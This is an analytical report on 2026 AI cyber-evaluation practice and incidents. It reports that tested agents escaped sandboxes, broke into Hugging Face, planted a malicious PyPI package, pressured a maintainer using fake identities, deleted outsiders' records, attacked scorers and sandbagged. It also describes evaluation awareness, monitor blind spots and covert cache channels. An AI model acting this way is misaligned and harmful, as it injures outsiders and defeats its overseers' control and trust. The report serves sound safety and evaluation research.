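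Recent *system cards*, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, describe frequent evaluation awareness. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 showed it at significant rates and didn't always voice it, and that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced it significantly more often than earlier models. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw it in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting, and in 50.6% at GPT-6 Astra's highest setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. OpenAI was still describing awareness as a growing problem in December, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), a secondary summary.

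There is some direct evidence that awareness of being tested can make a model look better behaved. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic reports that when it suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test, certain kinds of misbehaviour became modestly more common, especially cooperation with misuse. Anthropic suggests another explanation, that wondering about a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, the same caution would protect real users too.

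OpenAI estimated the effect of test awareness by having GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continue, in simulation, 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models. GPT-6 Astra mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.6% of cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.8%. GPT-6 Astra also had 53% fewer serious misbehaviour flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference was about 57% when OpenAI excluded every case in which either model had mentioned a test, so stated awareness doesn't explain the improvement, though unstated awareness still might.

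Evaluators face the opposite question when a model behaves badly and says it thought the situation was fake. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined this after the July incident in which that model targeted real people during an AISI test. In simulated versions of the incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Tests of models from other companies gave similar results.

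They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it thought the situation was simulated. That seems right, because the same mistaken belief could lead to the same action outside a test. Good behaviour from a model that has recognised a test deserves less weight, since the model may not think it is being tested in ordinary use and may then behave differently.

### What the countermeasures cost

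Private and freshly written tasks are the main defence against contamination. OpenAI built a second version of ExploitBench from flaws disclosed after GPT-6 Astra's training data ended. It stays fresh only for models whose training data ends before the disclosures, so developers have to keep rebuilding it. SRE-Bench, which OpenAI also used, avoids public flaws by drawing its 262 tasks from 19 privately written programs, but writing new software takes longer than collecting published flaws. Neither approach prevents a model from attacking the scoring system or underperforming on purpose.

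Transcript review catches cheating and some contamination, but it takes a lot of time. At 15 minutes per run, reviewing one model's 475 runs in AISI's study would take about three working weeks. Reading only the runs that the monitor flagged would take 9 to 17 hours, depending on the model. Relying on the flags is safe only if the monitor misses very little, and AISI could estimate its miss rate only from kinds of cheating that people had already recognised. AISI warns that faster model releases may leave outside evaluators too little time for the checks that a high-confidence result needs.

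Evaluators can sometimes test the result directly instead of reading about it. On SEC-bench Pro, a benchmark for finding flaws, OpenAI has a second agent repair the part of the program that contains the assigned flaw and check whether the model's attack still works. If it does, the model used something other than the assigned flaw. This check takes extra computation for each success, and it doesn't show whether the model found the assigned flaw or remembered it.

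Independent logs, such as records of network traffic kept where the model can't change them, show what a model did regardless of what it wrote. A security alert revealed the attempt on AISI's evaluation systems, and AISI has since added real-time monitoring of its evaluations (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Someone still has to decide whether each recorded action was within the rules. Logs are also much better at exposing cheating than sandbagging. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to attack an out-of-scope service, a monitor with access to the model's actions and reasoning caught every successful attack. The company's general monitoring system missed most cases of deliberate underperformance, where the only evidence available was a wrong answer or code that didn't work.

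Clearer instructions take very little effort to write. In AISI's simulations of a hard cyber task, GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention internet access. When AISI ruled it out more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500. METR also thinks the wording of a task affects how often models cheat. However, a developer can't foresee every rule a model will need after release, so a test with perfect instructions may make the model's conduct look better than it would be in use.

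Developers can also train models not to cheat. OpenAI penalises cheating during training. To test whether this also works in an unfamiliar situation, it planted a second flag outside the target in some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the planted service in 55.4% of attempts. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3% of attempts. This is a large improvement, but the test covered only two planted services. GPT-6 Astra also reasoned about being tested more often in this test than in the simulated coding work, mostly about whether the task was deliberately impossible, so suspicion may have contributed to its good behaviour.

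Only the developer can do this training, and evaluators have to check its effect again for each new model. They would see less cheating whether the training had worked or the model had merely learned to avoid detection. METR said it could become more worried about catastrophic misalignment if future models showed far fewer visible faults. It added that telling the two explanations apart requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which traditional pre-release testing doesn't provide.

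## Can dangerous capabilities be tested without harming outsiders?

To find out what a model could do for an attacker, evaluators switch off its filters and often connect it to the internet, because a real attacker might have an unfiltered model and internet access. Both choices make the test more dangerous for outsiders, since a model that leaves the simulated network can reach real people's machines without the filters that might have stopped it. Outsiders' safety then depends on *containment*, the isolation and monitoring that keep the model's actions inside the test.

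AISI says it judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It had some warning. In March 2026 it released a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of their sandboxes, the isolated environments they run in. In April it reported that an agent in one of its own sandboxes had identified AISI by name, inferred who was operating it and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. By the end of July, agents being tested at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all acted against real people or organisations.

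### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI tested a group of models in a sandbox without their usual guardrails because it expected them to stay inside. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the models exploited a software flaw to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, the flaw was a zero-day in a package-registry proxy, a service that passes software downloads into an isolated network.

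Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, dates the attack to 11–13 July. The agents had reached Hugging Face's live production systems, and the campaign involved four accounts on four outside services. Hugging Face recovered a record of about 17,600 actions by the agents.

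METR, which investigated independently, reported in August that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of the agents joined the attack, according to METR. It judged that their main aim was to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. If METR is right, the attack on another company's systems was an extreme case of cheating on an evaluation.

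### Anthropic's tests with an accidental connection

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents, which it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations. In September it disclosed a fourth and published a fuller assessment. Anthropic says that an outside partner built all the tests. Each was a capture-the-flag task with a fictional target and a prompt stating that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. The runs lasted 10 to 34 hours.

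Anthropic is most concerned about the run in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository where programmers get most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security vendor's database. In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to that of its fictional target. It copied user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped after identifying them as real. In the fourth incident, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task.

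Anthropic found all four incidents by searching old transcripts, and it found the January one about seven months after it happened. Two of the organisations it contacted after the first search hadn't noticed the intrusion. That search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, so Anthropic widened it to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of these for Claude to review. Claude found the four known incidents again but nothing else as serious. This is a useful check on the method, but four known cases can't show how many unknown ones the search would miss.

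OpenAI had a similar incident, separate from the Hugging Face attack, in an evaluation with the testing company Irregular. SC Media reports that the supposedly isolated environment could reach the internet and that the fictional target's name matched a real domain, so the model attacked a real website. Irregular later traced the incidents its customers had publicly disclosed to one issue in one evaluation scenario. It fixed the problem and notified those affected. Anthropic doesn't name its partner in its assessment, but Irregular's statement suggests that Irregular was the partner. If so, one supplier's mistake led to incidents at two leading developers. Sharing a testing partner makes results easier to compare, but a single fault can then affect several developers' evidence at once.

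Other developers, including Meta, Google and China's Moonshot AI, have also disclosed undesired behaviour by their agents, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Meta's case involved its Muse Spark model and exposed weaknesses in testing environments and access controls.

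### AISI's tests of 25–28 July

AISI was using seven models to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. It had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and no agent broke out of its sandbox. The 19 unsanctioned actions came from 10 of the 122 runs.

In its attempted supply-chain attack, Mythos 5 created several fake identities to pressure the open-source project's maintainer into accepting malicious code. When someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent messages and files to strangers and tried to plant instructions where other people's AI tools might follow them. One agent left public notes offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

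On the morning of 28 July, three days after this behaviour began, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. The maintainer had refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious had opened it in a secure, isolated environment. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted.

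Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 out-of-bounds actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) went out of bounds, compared with 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 runs by the other five models. The runs weren't independent, because later agents reused what earlier ones had left, so 21% is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would behave this way.

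### What caused the incidents

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's four incidents | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the tester intend internet access? | No | No | Yes |
| How agents reached outsiders | They exploited an unknown flaw | They used a connection left open by mistake | They used the connection AISI gave them |
| First sign of trouble | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion | Anthropic searched old transcripts | An alert flagged unusual traffic |
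| Effect on outsiders | Intrusion into production systems | Intrusions; data copied and deleted | Attempted attacks; no known harm |

Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been offline as intended. That is probably right, but intending to isolate the tests was not enough at OpenAI, where the models broke the isolation. AISI would have had to make a different decision about access.

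Faulty or nearly impossible tasks probably contributed. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going out of scope. AISI thinks such tasks push models towards breaking rules, though some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed. AISI is adding checks that each task is solvable by the intended route. The most realistic tests, such as Zero Energy, can't pass this check because they have no intended route. Evaluators who run open-ended tests like these have to assume that an agent may get stuck and look for ways to go out of scope.

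Late detection gave the agents more time to do damage. AISI caught the activity through general security monitoring and had no monitoring specific to the evaluation. When Anthropic tested its newer monitors on its own incidents, those that can block actions in real time reliably caught the behaviour. Other new monitors, which read a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because they treated the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. A rule that blocks every unapproved connection avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the model's reasoning.

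The models' own choices also mattered. In July Anthropic had described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the real internet as a simulation. It later said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on their statements. It reran the models from points in the original transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real didn't meaningfully change Mythos 5's actions until that evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was in scope, and it attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised. The research model that had stopped of its own accord continued the attack in most reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

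Anthropic concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, but it found no sign that they had goals beyond the task. This is only partly reassuring, because an agent pursuing only its assigned task can still delete an outsider's records.

AISI was harsher on Mythos 5 in its 23 October inquiry into its own incident. Its researchers gave the model a summary of its actions and repeatedly edited the summary to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The Indian Express reports that the attack rate did not fall. The model's mistaken justifications always favoured the idea that its targets were simulated, which is hard to explain as random error. Anthropic also replayed the AISI case from one point in the transcript. Kumari reports that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

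Anthropic found that Mythos 5 stopped when it had unambiguous evidence that its target was real, while AISI found that a direct statement didn't stop it. These findings seem to conflict, but the two investigations replayed different incidents, and a sentence in a summary may be less convincing than evidence the model discovers for itself. Either way, telling a model that its target is real isn't a dependable safeguard.

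### What the testers changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. On 1 October, about nine weeks after the alert, it said it could resume most of its testing. With support from the NCSC, it had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring, and reassessed the design of its evaluations and environments. Staff must now justify internet access for an evaluation, which was previously the default. Introducing the October inquiry, AISI (2026) said evaluation environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

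Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It set requirements that partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. It also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of the four incidents, initially for eight weeks, and allowed its employees to share confidential information with METR.

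Anthropic's review of its models' activity also found problems outside hacking tests. UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests*, relaying TechCrunch, reports that models asked to find material online had exploited websites, including some run by US government agencies. One agent sent Philadelphia police a false murder report. Anthropic has now cut off live internet access for all its internal agent evaluations, and says it will drop some of them or move them offline.

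After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reduced the connections through which its models might reach the internet, but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. In late September it found that an agent in a supposedly offline training environment had reached another company's chatbot. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and restarted it on 1 October without internet access, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

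OpenAI also set AI agents to attack its defences. The agents found vulnerabilities in almost every service it had left connected, and each vulnerability gave them limited internet access. They also escaped from the virtual machines meant to confine them and found a way to communicate covertly through a processor's cache. OpenAI has fixed flaws, reported them to vendors and added monitoring for agents' attempts to collaborate. *Securing our frontier model training environment* covers OpenAI's internal evaluations as well as its training.

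Governments have also published guidance on containment. On 16 October three US agencies, including NIST, issued ten voluntary practices for handling cases in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* says they advise allowing only listed network connections, routed through a monitored gateway, and placing traps that reveal when an agent has gone out of bounds. Operators should check that every layer of containment works before restarting agents after an incident. The Australian government's cyber security website also has guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*. In Britain, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development, but says the institute isn't seeking to impose requirements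 on developers.

### How much realism isolation costs

Evaluators fall behind when they pause testing, because models keep improving. If the leading models' time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by about a third in nine weeks. Stricter isolation makes each new test slower to prepare, because someone has to copy in every tool and document the agent might need. It also makes results from before and after the change hard to compare, since an agent that could download a tool in June may have to write its own in November.

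OpenAI says live internet access isn't necessary for "most evaluation". As a replacement, it has built an "offline world" of indexed and cached web pages, which agents can browse without touching the real sites.

AISI's November test supports this, because both Astra models solved the Zero Energy range without internet access. Help Net Security reports that they formed hypotheses, designed experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. Isolation can also improve a measurement, because the agent can't search online for the solution.

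The range still differed from an ordinary company network in ways that are harder to fix. It had no cloud services for managing logins, which most organisations use. AISI also switched off a set of Windows protections, including one that guards stored credentials, because they worked poorly in virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. Evaluators could build copies of cloud services, but they would have to keep updating them. They can't copy members of the public, so to test an attack that depends on deceiving someone, they need a consenting volunteer or a simulated person.

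A model that fails a test offline might have succeeded if it could have downloaded something it needed. Isolation therefore weakens the argument that a model is safe because it failed, but does little to weaken evidence that a model is dangerous.

Engineering is less able to restore realism in tests of conduct, where a model's awareness of being evaluated can distort the results. In Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI incident, two newer models acted harmfully much less often than Mythos 5 did, and only after correctly saying that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise the test.

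### Can evaluators show that containment works?

The claim that a model can't escape its test environment is hard to prove, like any other claim about what a model cannot do. OpenAI's attacking agents proved that its earlier containment could be breached, but their work is weaker evidence that the repaired version will hold, especially against a model more capable than those agents. Evaluators also have to choose the containment before they have tested how capable the model is.

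Using one AI system to test another's containment carries its own risk. The US agencies recommend it only where out-of-scope actions couldn't harm critical systems. Removing a connection is safer than guarding it, because the safety claim then depends on less software. But the virtual machine escapes show that disconnecting the internet doesn't remove every weakness, and Zero Energy's router fault shows that even a careful design can have configuration errors. That fault put no outsiders at risk because AISI had kept the internet disconnected.

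Evaluators can at least keep better records. SC Media proposes that every evaluation leave a "receipt". If a tester discovers months later that an environment was misconfigured, its clients should be able to find out whether their own runs were affected. Clients need this information to find anyone the model harmed and to know which scores to discard, since an unplanned connection can give a model help the scoring didn't allow for.

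### What the incidents add to the evidence

The incidents are more convincing evidence of capability than any simulated network could have provided, because the targets were real and nobody had prepared them for a test. OpenAI's agents found an unknown flaw, escaped through it and reached another company's production systems without a human directing the attack. But nobody can tell from a few successes discovered afterwards how many other attempts failed.

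Neither AISI's nor Anthropic's rate of unsanctioned action can be used to predict how often a released model would act this way. At AISI, 10 of 122 runs (about 8%) included unsanctioned action. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs out of the 141,000 transcripts it searched (about one in 23,500). AISI's agents all had internet access and a very hard task, while Anthropic hasn't said how many of its runs had a working connection, or how many of those gave the model a reason to use it.

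The incidents also raise doubts about earlier tests of conduct. Anthropic had noticed milder forms of the same behaviour in previous models, but its pre-release audits did not show how severe it could be. Anthropic had never tested models on a hacking exercise that had mixed signs of being real and could not be solved within its scope. It has since added such a task to its pre-release tests, and thinks other gaps probably remain. Good results on conduct tests are therefore a poor reason to relax containment for the next evaluation.

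## What do test results say about attacks on defended, real systems?

OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can develop, without human help, working zero-day exploits in many real-world critical systems that are hardened against attack. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Most cyber ranges have been much easier to attack than hardened systems, so a high score on one is only indirect evidence that a model meets either criterion.

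### What the early ranges leave out

AISI's early ranges start the agent inside the network, with no active defenders or defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alerts. After Claude Mythos Preview completed one of these ranges, The Last Ones, AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside. AISI said it couldn't be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

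Defenders matter because they get many chances to notice a long attack. Suppose an agent would take over an undefended network in 60% of runs. On a defended network, suppose it must also take 100 actions that a security team might notice, each with a 1% chance of getting it shut out. The chance that it gets through all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so its overall success rate falls to about 22%. With 300 such actions, it falls to about 3%. These figures are invented, and real alerts aren't independent, but a team that misses nearly every warning sign can still stop most long attacks.

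Endpoint detection software does part of this work automatically. It may also delete the attacker's tools, so the agent has to use some of its budget to replace them. A range without such software doesn't test whether the agent can recover.

If a test doesn't penalize an agent for setting off alarms, the agent has no reason to avoid them. It may scan every machine and try every password because that is the fastest way to make progress, and its success may depend on methods that would get it caught on a defended system. But a noisy run doesn't prove that the agent couldn't be quiet, since nobody asked it to be. Irregular's evasion challenges do require agents to avoid detection, and GPT-6 Astra did hardly better on them than its predecessor.

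Tests that start the model inside the network don't measure whether it can get in. If a model could get into one company in 20, and fully compromised 60% of the networks it entered, it would fully compromise 3% of the companies it attacked. That rate might be useless to a spy who wants one particular company's secrets, but a criminal who will accept any victim would need only about 33 attempts on average to succeed. The criminal could also skip the break-in by buying stolen passwords.

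Real networks also have weaknesses that the ranges lack. Zero Energy, for example, had no real users to deceive and none of the old, neglected systems that build up in most companies, according to Help Net Security. Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the range may be more secure than many live company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. So we can't assume that a range always overstates the threat to an ordinary company.

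### Tests that add defences

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that anyone can download, and it includes several of the missing features. One part tests how well an agent attacks websites, a common way into a network. It has 110 flaws in 15 real web applications. Eighteen were zero-days, 56 were already public, and the researchers planted the other 36. The agent receives only each application's address.

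The other part consists of eight simulated company networks with 156 machines in total. Only 43 are on a route the attacker can use, and the rest are decoys. The agent receives the address of an entry point, has to break in, and then tries to spread. Some networks run antivirus software or contain honeypots, fake services that reveal an intruder who touches them. Some machines restart from time to time, which cuts off an agent that hasn't arranged a way back in. In some networks, a second AI agent defends by reacting to noisy scans and repeated failed logins.

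The researchers tested six systems, each a model paired with a scaffold, and gave each system three attempts at every task. Each attempt was limited to two hours and to 150 steps on the web tasks or 500 on the networks.

| System | Web flaws, average attempt | Web flaws, at least once in three | Network tasks, average attempt | Network tasks, at least once in three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with Codex | 16.1% | 28.2% | 31.7% | 43.9% |
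| Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code | 14.5% | 26.4% | 15.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max with Qwen Code | 12.4% | 20.9% | 13.0% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro with Claude Code | 8.2% | 18.2% | 12.2% | 19.5% |
| GLM-5.1 with Claude Code | 8.2% | 15.5% | 11.4% | 19.5% |
| Kimi-2.6 with Kimi Code | 3.0% | 8.2% | 5.7% | 12.2% |

The web score may make GPT-5.5 look less dangerous than it is. It exploited 31 of the 110 flaws (28%) at least once, but those 31 came from 12 of the 15 applications, so its chance of finding a flaw it could exploit in a given application was much higher than 28%. An attacker needs only one serious enough flaw in a website to get into a network. Some of the flaws in the benchmark merely reveal information, though, so GPT-5.5 wouldn't necessarily have gained control of all 12.

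The evidence on defences is mostly descriptive. When antivirus software removed a web shell, a small program that lets an attacker run commands on a web server, agents rewrote it and quickly regained access. Software that only recognises known malicious files is therefore weak protection against an agent that can write new ones. The agents were much worse at staying hidden. They repeatedly triggered honeypots and log warnings that a real security team could have used to find them.

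The 31.7% average covers networks with and without these defences, so it isn't a success rate against defended networks. To measure the defences' effect, researchers would have to test the same network with them on and off, as ExploitGym did with software protections.

Many of the agents' failures in AgentCyberRange came from poor planning and had little to do with defences. Agents wasted steps on machines that had no usable flaw. In one network they broke into the company's internal wiki but never searched it properly for the passwords they needed to go further, and an agent built for security testing failed on the same cases. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 about the network's layout and specific weaknesses, its average rose to 46.3%. Poor planning may no longer hold back the strongest models. Both Astra models found their way through Zero Energy without such hints, though they had much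 larger budgets.

AgentCyberRange has no cloud login systems, Windows domains (groups of centrally managed Windows machines) or phishing. Zero Energy tests an attack on Windows domains, and of AISI's tests so far, it comes closest to an attack on a defended company. Besides endpoint protection, it has encrypted or signed internal traffic and a separate machine for administrators. Diario TI reports that the NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete route to the goal. The models still succeeded repeatedly, which is good evidence that careful configuration alone wouldn't stop them in a network like this one.

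Nobody was watching the network, though, and Haigh said the result was not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so a team that noticed the attack and shut it out within five hours would have stopped all 12. Haigh thinks defenders could detect such attacks, but that detection helps only if they react in time. Mathur reports that AISI plans to run the next version of Zero Energy from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside, which should show how much of the difficulty lies in getting in.

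Detection tools can miss an AI agent even when it makes no effort to hide. AISI had several leading models attack a test copy of its own systems that had the same defences as the live ones. One basic commercial alerting product didn't flag any of the agents' activity as a security event. This was one product in one organisation, but a company that relied on something similar would have had no warning.

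### From capability to risk

Even a perfect test against a defended network would not show how much harm to expect. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, point out that a risk assessment must identify what could go wrong and estimate how often it will happen and how bad it will be. A benchmark identifies a danger but supplies only part of the estimate of how often it will occur, because the rest depends on whether attackers adopt the technology.

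They expect attackers to adopt it if it cuts costs, lets them attack more targets at once, requires little expertise, or helps them get past defences. The damage then depends on who adopts it, whether they can do something that was impossible before, and how many new attackers join in.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. The FBI saw no notable increase in reported cases in 2023, even though language models can write convincing emails very cheaply and OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022. An industry group that counts phishing attacks saw a sudden drop after March 2023 and attributed it to the closure of a service that gave away free domain names. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing emails probably wasn't what limited the scammers. These counts can't show how many scammers switched to AI without sending more emails, but they are good evidence against a large early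 surge in phishing.

Flynn and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to find out in advance what limits attackers. They studied more than 12,000 real attempts, in 20 countries, to use AI in cyberattacks, and identified seven typical kinds of attack, such as phishing and malware. They divided each kind into the stages of its *attack chain*, which runs from gathering information about a target to achieving the attacker's final aim. For each stage, they asked whether AI could greatly reduce the resources an attacker needs. They recommend that evaluators concentrate on the resource-intensive stages where it could.

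How much a model saves an attacker depends partly on which stage of the attack it helps with. In a hypothetical attack costing $10,000, the attacker spends $500 on writing deceptive emails, $6,000 on finding a way in, and $3,500 on spreading through the network. A model that writes the emails for free saves the attacker 5%, while one that halves the cost of finding a way in saves 30%, even if it fails most of the tasks in a benchmark.

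The framework answers part of Lukošiūtė and Swanda's criticism well, because it ties a test score to something attackers care about. It doesn't estimate how many attackers will use the saving. Its data also come from attempts that Google's threat analysts could see, so it may miss the attackers who hide best. Flynn and colleagues thought AI could be particularly effective at hiding an attacker's presence and keeping access. AgentCyberRange supports this view for antivirus software, which agents could get around, but not for avoiding detection by a person or a honeypot.

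### Attacks and discoveries outside the laboratory

In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which its coding agent had done most of the work. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, call it the first publicly reported case of a largely autonomous attack at scale outside a laboratory. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which got the agent to carry out the attacks by presenting them as defensive security testing. The group used the agent against about 30 organisations, and a small number of the intrusions succeeded.

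Anthropic estimated that the agent carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, including finding and exploiting flaws, stealing credentials and sorting the stolen data. If that share reflects the labour involved, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. The real increase was probably smaller, because the agent exaggerated its findings and invented some results, so people had to check them. Much of the tooling was ordinary open-source software, but the agent's ability to use it against many targets at once was new.

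The case shows that at least one capable group found a model worth using, but we can't derive a success rate for autonomous attacks from it. People made the main decisions, and the model dates from 2025. The account also comes from Anthropic, which can observe only the attackers who use its models. A group running an open-weight model on its own machines is much harder to observe.

According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the NCSC said in March 2026 that attacks by current models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. The agents' behaviour in AgentCyberRange supports this. But the NCSC was describing models that could complete only a little more than half of a simulated company attack, and within weeks Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones. An attack being easy to detect also does little to protect a company that isn't monitoring its network, as AISI's experience with the basic alerting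 product suggests.

Outsiders can verify a reported flaw more easily than an account of an attack, because they can reproduce the flaw. During the AgentCyberRange tests, GPT-5.5 found a zero-day in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images and other content with AI. The flaw let an attacker write files outside the permitted folder, and might have led to control of the service. Liu and colleagues confirmed the agents' zero-days by hand. Together with the jump in vulnerability reports after Mythos Preview reached selected companies, findings like this are strong evidence that AI is reducing the effort needed to find flaws, which is one laborious stage of an attack. The attacker still has to write a working exploit, find a victim who hasn't installed the fix, and avoid being stopped afterwards.

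In August, Woodward and Rogoyski concluded from the campaigns observed by then that AI helps attackers exploit familiar weaknesses at a larger scale, but doesn't yet get them into systems with sound basic security. This describes those campaigns fairly but is a poor guide to what models can do, since OpenAI's agents had used a previously unknown flaw in July on their way into Hugging Face.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's criticism that a test score isn't a measure of risk still holds at the end of 2026, but several of their conditions for attackers to adopt AI now look much closer to being met. According to the NCSC, a full attempt at its simulated company attack costs about £65. The espionage campaign showed that attackers could pursue many targets in parallel. Access is also widening. Kimi K3, an open-weight model released in July, completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, and the NCSC thinks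 it highly likely that AI tools will enable more state and non-state groups to break into systems. The case for adoption is still weakest on whether AI can get past defenders.

There is still little evidence of actual damage from AI-enabled attacks. In December Engadget blamed an "AI-powered hack" for outages lasting days at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, but didn't explain what the AI had done. Little damage followed ChatGPT's release, but that isn't a strong reason to expect the same again. ChatGPT helped attackers write emails, which already took little effort, whereas these models replace the skilled, slow work of breaking into a network.

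### How much AI helps a human attacker

*Uplift* is the difference a model makes to what a person can do. If 5% of novices can complete an attack with ordinary tools and 25% can do it with a model's help, the uplift is 20 percentage points. For an expert, the uplift may mostly be time saved.

Evaluators often use a substitute for uplift that is easier to measure. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) distinguishes uplift from autonomy, where the AI carries out the attack itself, but it assesses uplift with capture-the-flag puzzles that AI agents solve with no human attacker involved. The results show which of the AI's skills a person might be able to use, but not whether a novice would know what to ask for or whether an expert would gain anything.

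Tests of autonomy can still set a lower limit on uplift for people with no skill. With an unrestricted copy of GPT-6.2 Astra and the same setup, someone who could never have attacked Zero Energy could give the model the goal and wait, and their chance of success would rise from almost nothing to roughly the model's own. The RAND study by Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues likewise argues that AI agents put offensive hacking within reach of novices. Outside the test, the novice would also have to get past the model's safeguards, reach a real network and set up the software.

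This reasoning doesn't work for experts, who may already succeed without the model. An expert could correct the planning mistakes that agents made in AgentCyberRange, so an expert and a model together might do much better than either alone. But the expert might lose time checking invented results, as the espionage group did. AISI didn't measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker on Zero Energy.

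A controlled trial would better measure uplift, meaning how much the model helps people carry out attacks. Researchers would randomly assign people to work with or without the model, give both groups the same tools and internet access, and analyse novices and experts separately. Lukošiūtė and Swanda mention benchmarks from 2024 that included human uplift trials on capture-the-flag challenges. Those trials are weak evidence about uplift against defended systems today, because they predate models that can run a long attack unaided and the challenges had no defenders.

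A trial of this kind would need about 80 people in each group to detect a rise in success from 20% to 40% with the usual statistical standards (80% power and a 5% significance level). If each of the 160 participants spent 20 hours on a cyber range, the trial would take 3,200 hours of their time, and a new model might come out before the trial ended.

### Defenders use the same models

A company can use a model to look for flaws in its own network before an attacker does. When AISI did this, every model it tried found something worth patching. Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said in June that the British government was using leading models to find flaws that would once have taken "weeks or months" to find (Witts, *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*, 2026). AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces joint work with the NCSC that also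 covers using AI to strengthen systems and detect threats.

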